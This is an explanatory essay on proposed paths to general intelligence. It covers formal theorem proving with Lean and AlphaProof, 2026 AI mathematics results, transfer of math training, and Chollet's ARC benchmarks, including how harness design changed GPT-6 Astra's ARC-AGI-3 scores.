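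Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, as Fortune (2026) reported in January. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026). Its investors include Nvidia, Google and a British government fund, Sovereign AI (2026), which says the company's systems are meant to learn beyond the limits of human-generated data. Nvidia is also working with the company on computing infrastructure for reinforcement learning. The funding reflects investors' confidence in Silver but isn't evidence that he is right, since Ineffable had no product, revenue or public roadmap at the time, as The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence* noted.

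The plan is more radical than reinforcement learning on language models. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia, another investor, say that the system will use no pre-training or imitation and will discover everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience. If it worked, it would be much better evidence for the reward-is-enough hypothesis than any result with a language model, because the system's abilities could not have come from human text. But Huang and Lin also say that the system will learn "in a world built to teach it". If the hard-paths hypothesis is right, building that world is the difficult part, and its designers will need to know a good deal about what leads to general intelligence before they start.

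## Proving theorems

Some researchers think theorem proving could lead to general intelligence because it offers a large supply of tasks and a reward that nobody has to judge, both of which a system needs to learn from its own experience. There are infinitely many statements to prove, and a computer can check a proof if it is written out in enough detail.

### A proof that a computer can check

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking mathematics in a formal language, in which every expression has one exact meaning. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give this example of a statement in Lean, a popular proof assistant:

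`∀ P Q, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P`

It means that for any two statements P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then so is "Q and P". The proof is just as short:

`fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`

This is a tiny program that takes a proof of "P and Q", which consists of a proof of P, named hp, and a proof of Q, named hq. It returns the two in the opposite order, and that pair is a proof of "Q and P". If it returned ⟨hp, hq⟩ instead, Lean would reject it, because the first item must be a proof of Q and hp is a proof of P.

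Lean does this checking with a small program called the kernel. People can add any search tool on top of it. A faulty tool may fail to find a proof, but the kernel will reject any wrong proof it produces. For longer proofs, people use commands called tactics, which do things like simplify an equation or split a problem into cases. Lean builds the detailed proof from these commands.

The problem is then to prove or disprove as many statements as possible from a list, and the score is the number of proofs the kernel accepts. No program can settle every mathematical statement, so a more realistic standard is to prove what the best human mathematicians can.

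Newell, Shaw and Simon made the first attempt in 1956, before they turned to chess. Their Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. It worked backwards from the theorem using rules of thumb they had supplied, and it could only do logic.

### Szegedy's argument

Christian Szegedy, then at Google, made a detailed case for this route in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a draft of a paper he published in 2020. Autoformalization means having a machine translate ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language and verify the result. Szegedy predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning within a decade, and thought the best way to get there was to build a superhuman mathematician first. His argument rests on five assumptions:

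1. All reasoning about precisely specified things is mathematical reasoning.
2. A system that can learn to reason in almost any area of mathematics can do the same in any science, once the science has a precise formal description.
3. To become that good, the system needs most of human mathematics to practise on. Nearly all of it is in ordinary language, so the system must learn to translate.
4. Translating and proving improve each other.
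5. This feedback loop can start from very little data and keep going.

The third assumption is partly about how much human work formal proofs take. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took more than 20 person-years. A machine could invent its own theorems instead, but it would need a way to tell which were interesting, and Szegedy knew of no good definition of "interesting". He also thought people would struggle to understand the mathematics it produced.

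The fourth assumption relies on proof as a partial check on translation. A correct translation of a textbook theorem should be provable, whereas a program that turns descriptions into software has no such signal when it misunderstands a description. But a wrong translation may be provable too. If a program turned "there are infinitely many primes" into "for every number there is a larger one", a prover would confirm it at once. Szegedy therefore required translations to be "non-trivially" true, which he admitted was a fuzzy condition. He also warned that the training loop might never get going, train on its own mistakes, fill up with statements it could not prove, or get stuck in one area of mathematics.

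Unlike proving formal statements, translating ordinary language into them isn't a simply defined problem, because no proof assistant's kernel can check whether a translation means the same as the original. Slides published by the Topos Institute (2026) still put this problem first among four challenges for large-scale autoformalization.

The step to general intelligence depends mostly on the second assumption, whose condition is hard to meet. A doctor has to decide which of a patient's remarks matter, and what the patient means by "tired", before putting any of it into a formal statement. Szegedy expected a good translator to handle such things, but a patient's history provides no theorem to test the translation against. He also described the finished system as a reasoning component for other AI systems, to be combined with perception, and such a component would be very useful but less than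 general intelligence.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines machine translation of mathematics with the method of AlphaZero. Hubert and colleagues trained it in four stages:

1. A neural network with 3 billion parameters learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics written by people.
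3. A version of Google's language model Gemini translated about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and learned from the attempts that worked.

The translations did not have to be right, because a mistranslated problem is still a formal statement that AlphaProof can practise on. This avoided one of the dangers Szegedy had warned about.

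At each point in a proof, Lean displays the facts established so far and the goals that remain. The network reads this display, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search then tries the suggestions, as AlphaZero tried moves. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score better. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the system has to prove all of them, but only the longest part counts towards the score. Splitting a proof into parts of 3 and 10 steps scores −10, while parts of 6 and 7 steps score −7. The scoring therefore rewards dividing a problem into parts of similar length.

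For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning during the test. It generates many variations on the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and practises on them until it can prove the original. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved with different amounts of computing per problem. A TPU is one of Google's specialised chips.

| Computing per problem | High-school competitions | Past Olympiads | Putnam (undergraduate) |
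|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 TPU-days, with variations | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 TPU-days, with variations | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024).

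AlphaProof had help from people and other programs. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then took two or three days on each of the three problems it solved, while students get four and a half hours for three problems.

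AlphaProof is broader than AlphaZero in one respect, since a single learned model handles algebra and number theory, whereas AlphaZero needed a new model for each game. But with the most computing power, it solved 76% of past Olympiad problems in number theory and only 20% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. It can also only output Lean tactics, so nobody can test whether its skill carries over to medicine or law. Hubert and colleagues say that research mathematics would require it to invent new concepts, and that how to give a machine a sense of which mathematics is interesting remains an open question.

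### Olympiad gold in ordinary language

In 2025 two language models each scored 35 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof assistant and within the students' time limits. One was a version of Google's Gemini, and the Olympiad's coordinators marked its proofs. The other was an unreleased OpenAI model, and OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs.

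Both companies presented these models as general-purpose. But Google had given its model extra training on theorem-proving data and provided it with a collection of good solutions and some tips for Olympiad problems (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI said that it had not trained its model specifically for the Olympiad. It left many questions unanswered, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, including the psychologist Gary Marcus's question about how well the results would transfer to other sciences.

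Systems built for formal proof did about as well that year, given more time. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reported that the start-up Harmonic published Lean proofs for five of the six problems and ByteDance solved four, though both took days. So winning a gold medal doesn't seem to require a general-purpose model, which counts against the requirement claim at this level of mathematics.

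People had to read the language models' proofs, so these models also lacked the exact score that had made mathematics attractive. OpenAI's researchers saw this as an advantage. Sheryl Hsu, one of the model's developers, pointed out in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that most of the tasks people want help with have no single right answer. An answer may be mostly correct with a few errors, or correct but badly written. On this view, learning to grade written proofs prepares a model for general intelligence better than learning from a perfect checker does, which would make the less simply defined mathematical problems the most useful.

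### From exam questions to open problems

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of difficult original problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch introduced it in November 2024 and revealed a month later that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to almost all the questions. FrontierMath now includes a few problems that no mathematician had solved. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved the first of these, a question about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points), which Epoch had rated only moderately interesting.

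A final answer is much easier to check than a proof. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. After consulting experts, the company thought at least five attempts were probably correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

In August, OpenAI announced ten results on long-standing open problems, with proofs in Lean. The results came from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, its next major model, and the company said each had cost less than $2,000. Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

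On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. But the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who helped find three cubes that sum to 42, said people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model themselves (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

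Some of the results have been checked more thoroughly than others. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, after somebody found a sign error in a proof (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It revised fourteen others, and about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean (Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same percentage in late November. Sutherland expected most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Other mathematicians disagreed about the value of the release. Roland Bauerschmidt called some of the texts AI rubbish, while Michael Douglas said the day of publication began a new era for mathematics.

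Some mathematicians also suspected that the model had chosen some of its own problems, because the questions were so specialised that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not comment. If the mathematicians are right, the model has begun to pick out interesting questions, a task that Szegedy thought nobody knew how to specify.

### What a Lean proof leaves open

A correct Lean proof can still leave doubt about what someone has proved. In September, OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof that it said solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thought the code probably contained a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs (Hindustan Times'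 *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*).

On 26 October OpenAI said that it had also proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics. Such a proof is part of another million-dollar problem. The physicists OpenAI had entrusted with the proof released the Lean code in November. Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which shows that some limiting theory exists without establishing its main properties. The official statement of the problem explicitly rules out this kind of solution, so if Woit is right, the theorem that the kernel verified doesn't solve that part of the problem.

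OpenAI announced on the same day that it had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. If the result holds, 3-SAT can be solved faster than most researchers thought possible, though this would not show that P equals NP.

It is also unclear how much originality these results required. Mathematicians found that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Scientific American attributed the success to superhuman patience in assembling existing pieces. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". People combine existing ideas too, so doing so doesn't show that the model lacked understanding. But a system that has read most of the literature can find such combinations without being good at much else.

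### Does skill in mathematics carry over?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains in mathematics transfer to other tasks, using more than 20 language models trained to reason. Most of the models that had improved in mathematics did not improve correspondingly elsewhere. The training method seemed to affect transfer more than the model's size or design did.

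To check this, they trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Some copies learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement and was rewarded whenever its final answer was right. The table shows average scores in per cent. Of the imitating copies, it includes only the one that scored better in mathematics. "Other reasoning" covers science, medical questions, programming and planning, and "other tasks" includes following instructions and answering questions about a passage.

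| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for reinforcement on other reasoning, but the four scores they list average 51.0.)

Reinforcement and imitation both nearly doubled the mathematics score. Reinforcement also improved the other scores, while imitation cut the score on other tasks by more than half. Both methods used the same problems and answers, so the problems alone cannot explain the difference.

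A single test accounts for much of the apparent transfer. On ACPBench, which tests planning, the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 after reinforcement and to 68.6 after imitation. The low starting score suggests that the original model often failed to answer in the required form. Without ACPBench, reinforcement raised the average for other reasoning from 36.6 to 46.2, but imitation raised it only to 37.5. The losses after imitation may also be partly due to answers in the wrong form. The copy trained by imitation scored 1.7% on CoQA, which asks questions about a short text, but it had just learned to solve competition problems and could probably still understand such texts.

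Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement changed the model's internal representations and choice of words less than imitation did. In mathematics, it most affected logical connectives such as "but" and "so". This fits the idea that reinforcement strengthens useful habits the model already has. A model trained to imitate has to adopt another model's way of writing, and may lose some of its own abilities.

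So with the right training method, practice in mathematics can moderately improve a language model in other subjects. But Qwen3-14B-Base had already learned from text to answer science questions and follow instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that mathematics could have produced those abilities.

### Which came first

Much of the influence has run from general language models to theorem proving, although Szegedy expected a great machine mathematician to come first and general reasoning to follow. In 2022, Szegedy, Wu, Jiang and colleagues reported in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* that such models could translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly into formal language, a result they called surprising. Szegedy had thought that a translator would have to be bootstrapped through a long process of proving theorems. AlphaProof later used a language model to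 write its practice problems, and its own network was first trained to predict text.

Some training methods that were developed on mathematics have spread to general systems. OpenAI's Jerry Tworek said that the reinforcement learning system behind the company's Olympiad model had also helped train ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and a model that came second in a programming contest. Hsu said that OpenAI was applying the project's methods beyond mathematics. These statements come from the developers and concern shared methods, so they do not show that the mathematics itself made the other systems better.

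OpenAI's results on open problems are the weakest evidence on whether mathematical ability leads to general ability or the reverse. The company describes them as part of evaluating its models, and says it expanded this work because the models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Used this way, the problems test a model that already exists. OpenAI has not published how much mathematics went into training the model, and nobody outside the company can yet test what else it can do.

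## Solving unfamiliar puzzles

A high score in mathematics is hard to interpret when nobody outside the company knows how much mathematics the model was trained on. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought every test of skill had this problem. Developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data, and the system may be no better at anything else. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles to measure how well a system handles tasks that neither it nor its developers have seen before.

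### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires new skills. If two people reach the same level in Portuguese after 200 hours of lessons, and one of them already spoke Spanish, the other has learned more efficiently. For a single task, Chollet's measure is built around this fraction:

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

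Generalisation difficulty is high when a solution that works on the practice examples helps little on the test. The full measure averages over many tasks and ways of practising. Chollet defines each quantity with Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

Chollet defines intelligence as a property of the learner. He regards the learned model, such as a finished chess program, as a product of intelligence that is not itself intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have a general ability to learn, but a program may play well without one. He concluded that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task consists of learning many new tasks. He also limited his measure to tasks that matter to people, whereas Legg and Hutter's covers every computable environment.

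### A puzzle with one row

Each puzzle in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input.

Here is a small puzzle modelled on one of his, in which each grid is a single row of cells:

- Example 1: red, black, black, black, blue becomes black, black, black, red, blue.
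- Example 2: black, red, black, blue, black becomes black, black, red, blue, black.
- Test: red, red, black, black, black, blue, black becomes what?

The first example fits the rule "move red three cells to the right", but in the second, red moves only one cell. Both examples fit the rule "slide red towards blue until they touch". The answer is black, black, black, red, red, blue, black. To get it, the solver has to move the two red cells together as one object, though neither example contained such an object.

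Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and give 3.3 examples on average. In the original version, a solver had three attempts and had to get the grid's size and every cell right. The puzzles rely only on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after: the basics of counting and geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes and that some things pursue goals. They involve no language or facts about the world.

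A program can score the answers by comparing cells, so ARC is close to a simply defined problem. But the test only works if the puzzles are new to the solver, which comparing cells can't establish. Chollet therefore kept some puzzles private. He also avoided generating most of them by program, because a solver could then do well by working out how the program made them.

### What a solution would show

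In 2019 Chollet suggested that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations, including tasks that normally require human-like intelligence. He expected the solver's range to be close to that of human thought. His suggestion combines a requirement claim with a transfer claim. He called it highly speculative and compared it to the failed hope that progress in chess would bring broad abilities.

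His evidence was that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict how well they do at other mental tasks. This argument is weak by his own standards, because he had just explained that we can infer general ability from a person's skill at chess but not from a machine's. The same may be true of grid puzzles.

The claims grew bolder in June 2024, when Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a contest offering over $1 million and now run by a foundation of the same name. According to the launch text, *ARC Prize* (2024), a solution would at minimum open up a new way of programming and at maximum unlock "the tech tree towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence). That October, ARC Prize described AI's poor results on the puzzles as fairly strong evidence that researchers were missing something big.

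In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 did very well on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI". He added that he and his colleagues had repeated this dozens of times that year.

These statements are consistent if we separate two claims. One is that passing proves general intelligence, which means that only a system with general intelligence could pass. The other is that failing shows its absence, which means that any system with general intelligence would pass. Either can be true without the other. For example, anyone fluent in French can read a French menu, so a person who can't isn't fluent, but a tourist who knows fifty words of French may be able to read it too. By 2024 Chollet was defending only the claim about failing. That claim gives researchers a reason to work on the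 puzzles, but no reason to expect that solving them will produce general intelligence.

### The first two versions

People find the original puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reported that two people who tried the private puzzles solved 97% and 98% of them. The puzzles were much harder for machines. The program that won a 2020 contest solved about 20% by brute-force search. Its designer wrote a library of simple operations, such as rotating, recolouring or cropping, and the program tried combinations until one turned every example input into its output. With 100 operations there are 100 million sequences of four, which a computer can try quickly.

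Language models did worse than this search for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In the 2024 contest, systems that kept training on each puzzle's examples during the test reached 53.5%. Then a preview version of o3, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7% at about $26 a puzzle and 87.5% at about $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. OpenAI had trained this version on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training.

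ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 in the same format. A typical puzzle requires several rules in sequence and takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the original. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists resistance to brute-force search among the design goals. The designers tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure they were solvable by humans. The table gives scores in per cent for both versions. The systems were not all tested on the same sets of puzzles, so small differences in score mean little.

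| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contest winner, 2020 | 20 | – |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 5 | – |
| Contest winner, 2024 | 53.5 | – |
| o3 preview, 2024 | 75.7 to 87.5 | – |
| Contest winner, 2025 | – | 24 |
| CompressARC, 2025 | 20 to 34 | 4 |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | 45 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | 97.5 | 90.4 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached human level on the original puzzles by July 2026, and it solved nine-tenths of the harder ones.

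### Very small networks

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau described in 2025, has about 7 million parameters. GPT-3 has about 25,000 times as many. The model cannot use language and can only fill in grids. The paper describing it won first place among the papers in ARC Prize's 2025 contest.

The network works by repeated correction. It holds the puzzle $x$, a draft answer $y$ and a set of working numbers $z$. It updates the working numbers several times and then the draft:

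$$z\leftarrow f(x,y,z),\qquad y\leftarrow f(y,z)$$

The same small network $f$ does both jobs. During training, the learner compares the draft with the right answer after each round, for up to 16 rounds, and adjusts the network each time. A network with a few million parameters can therefore perform like a much deeper one.

Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the network on the worked examples from about a thousand puzzles, each in up to a thousand versions made by swapping colours and turning or flipping the grids. She included the examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers. The rules allow this because every solver sees those examples, but the network has to train on a new puzzle before it can answer it. She also trained separate copies of the design on hard Sudokus and on mazes.

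CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, learns from even less. For each puzzle, it starts with a network of random weights and trains it on that puzzle alone to find the shortest description of the grids. Its answer is the grid that makes the description shortest. This is a rough, practical version of the search for the shortest explanation. It solves between a fifth and a third of the original puzzles. Its designers built some of the symmetries of grids into the network.

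These results refute the claim that moderate scores on ARC-AGI-1 require general intelligence. A network with neither language nor general knowledge solved 45% of the puzzles, and it can't do anything else. Chollet estimated that brute-force search could have solved up to half of them years earlier. In December 2024, he also noted that a large group of low-compute contest entries scored 81% when combined.

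None of the small networks scored close to 100% on its own, and they did badly on ARC-AGI-2. A defender can say that the last puzzles to be solved are the ones that require general intelligence, but it would be hard to identify those puzzles in advance.

CompressARC is also a problem for the definition that inspired the test. It learns from almost no experience, so the fraction at the centre of Chollet's measure should be high for the puzzles it solves. Opus 5 solves far more puzzles, but only after training on an enormous amount of text. One system can therefore be more efficient than another but less broad, and most people who want general intelligence want breadth.

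### Games without instructions

The third version replaces puzzles with short video games. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In one game, the player has to discover by trial and error that the grid is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

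The designers tried to make the games new in a measurable way. They considered two games too similar if one program that could play both was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs put together. They also rejected levels that a player pressing keys at random would complete more than once in 10,000 tries.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human standard for a level is $h$ actions and the machine takes $a$, it gets

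$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, up to a cap slightly above 1. Twice as many actions as the human standard earn 25%, and ten times as many earn 1%. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it on first sight. The human standard is roughly the median among players who finished the level, so people who gave up don't count. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

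At the launch, no leading language model reached 1%. The summer before, a much simpler program called StochasticGoose had scored 12.58% in a contest on preview games. It was a small image-reading network that learned by reinforcement which actions would change the screen, and it mostly tried things until something worked. Its score isn't directly comparable because it faced only three hidden games, but it shows that a system can make some progress in these games without understanding much.

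Language models then improved quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and in July Opus 5 scored 30.2%. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### One model, two scores

The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. A language model has no built-in memory of earlier requests, so it can use only the game information that the harness sends each time. Before each move, a model like Astra also writes out private reasoning, which the harness never receives.

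The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, discards that private reasoning after each move. The model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible reply, so it loses any plan it didn't write there.

The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the history gets too long, it summarises it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, some of which appear here:

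| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Even with effort set to "none", when there should be little private reasoning to keep, the score rose by 61 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from how the adapter handles the game's history, though ARC Prize didn't separate this effect from that of keeping the reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

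Some harnesses do more than provide memory. Researchers at Duke University wrote one for a few public games, and with it Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In July, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered general settings available to every customer fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

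By that rule, 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra can do with its usual memory, which people also have when they play. The 62.7% score is better for comparing companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a harness without these features. On ARC Prize's official scale for comparing models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

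The gap also weakens the claim that failing the test shows a lack of general intelligence. In July OpenAI had found that keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and summarising its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Part of the model's apparent inability to learn had come from a test setup that prevented it from remembering.

### Why ARC Prize did not call it general intelligence

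Astra played very efficiently. With the adapter and maximum effort, it beat the human standard on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. It wrote compact notes on what each control did and where it was. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

It still did not describe Astra as AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. When it launched the games, it had said that a top score would not prove a system was AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and much of life has none of these. They also don't test whether a system keeps what it learns from one game to the next.

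Another reason comes from Chollet's 2019 paper, which said developers should not use such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than people are born with, because the comparison would be unfair. Astra learned from far more text than anyone could read, including a great deal about games and programming. Counting its moves measures its experience within a game but leaves out what it learned before and how much computing it used. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game across 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

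### Do the goalposts move?

People have long complained that critics of AI redefine intelligence whenever a machine succeeds. The writer Pamela McCorduck described critics who met each new ability with "that's not thinking". ARC looks like a clear example of this, since ARC Prize has replaced its test twice and calls the gap between AI and human intelligence a moving target.

The reply is that each new version removed a shortcut. ARC-AGI-2 made brute-force search less useful. ARC-AGI-3 was designed to address a subtler problem. A language model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, which leaves it little need to adapt to anything new. ARC Prize suspects that this happened, deliberately or not. The puzzle files represent colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number in its reasoning, though nobody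 had given it the code or mentioned ARC. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

The dates partly support this reply. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in late 2021, three years before o3's result, and Chollet had already listed the lack of interaction as a weakness of his puzzles in 2019. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the human standard was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, but ARC Prize soon made the test easier by lowering the standard to the median.

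But shortcuts don't explain all the successes. Chollet called o3's result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, and ARC Prize said much the same of Astra. If a system can show the ability a test was meant to measure and still lack general intelligence, the test measures only part of general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly argues that a definition tied so closely to one kind of puzzle may measure aptitude for that puzzle instead.

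The third version may also have a shortcut, because developers can now train models on similar games. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games. It improved on the previous model, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Ning thought these results were consistent with training on the genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

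In December 2024, Chollet wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard would stay fixed, which avoids the charge of changing it after the fact. But it is not a simply defined problem, because it covers every task that anyone might think of, and no program can check that nobody will think of another.

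## Short lists of missing abilities

People who look for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI keep finding the same few. Language models forget what a user told them last week, lose track of long projects and need far more practice than a person does. Many researchers now expect that fixing a few such weaknesses will lead to general intelligence.

Some people argue that better memory would produce general intelligence because current systems already have everything else it requires. Nobody claims that memory would be enough on its own, as people once claimed for chess. The claim that better memory is necessary is fairly easy to defend, since a system that can't learn anything new will do badly in unfamiliar settings. Showing that nothing else is missing is much harder, because one fault can hide another. If a car has a flat battery and an empty tank, the driver may find out about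 the tank only after replacing the battery.

### Four lists

| Author and date | Missing abilities |
|---|---|
| Mikolov and colleagues, 2015 | communicating in language; learning that keeps skills and builds on them |
| Stuart Russell, 2019 | real understanding of language; cumulative learning of concepts; discovering abstract actions; managing one's own thinking |
| Yann LeCun, 2024 | understanding the physical world; lasting memory; reasoning; planning |
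| Demis Hassabis, 2026 | continual learning; better memory; more efficient use of context; long-term reasoning and planning |

The earliest of these lists came with a training plan. In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) proposed a text-only "kindergarten" for machines. A scripted Teacher would set tasks in a small simulated world and give a reward only when the machine's response exactly matched one on a stored list. Mikolov and colleagues expected a machine that mastered this simply defined problem to learn new tasks quickly once connected to the real world. They thought the learning methods of the time would fail because those methods couldn't store skills in long-term memory and combine them.

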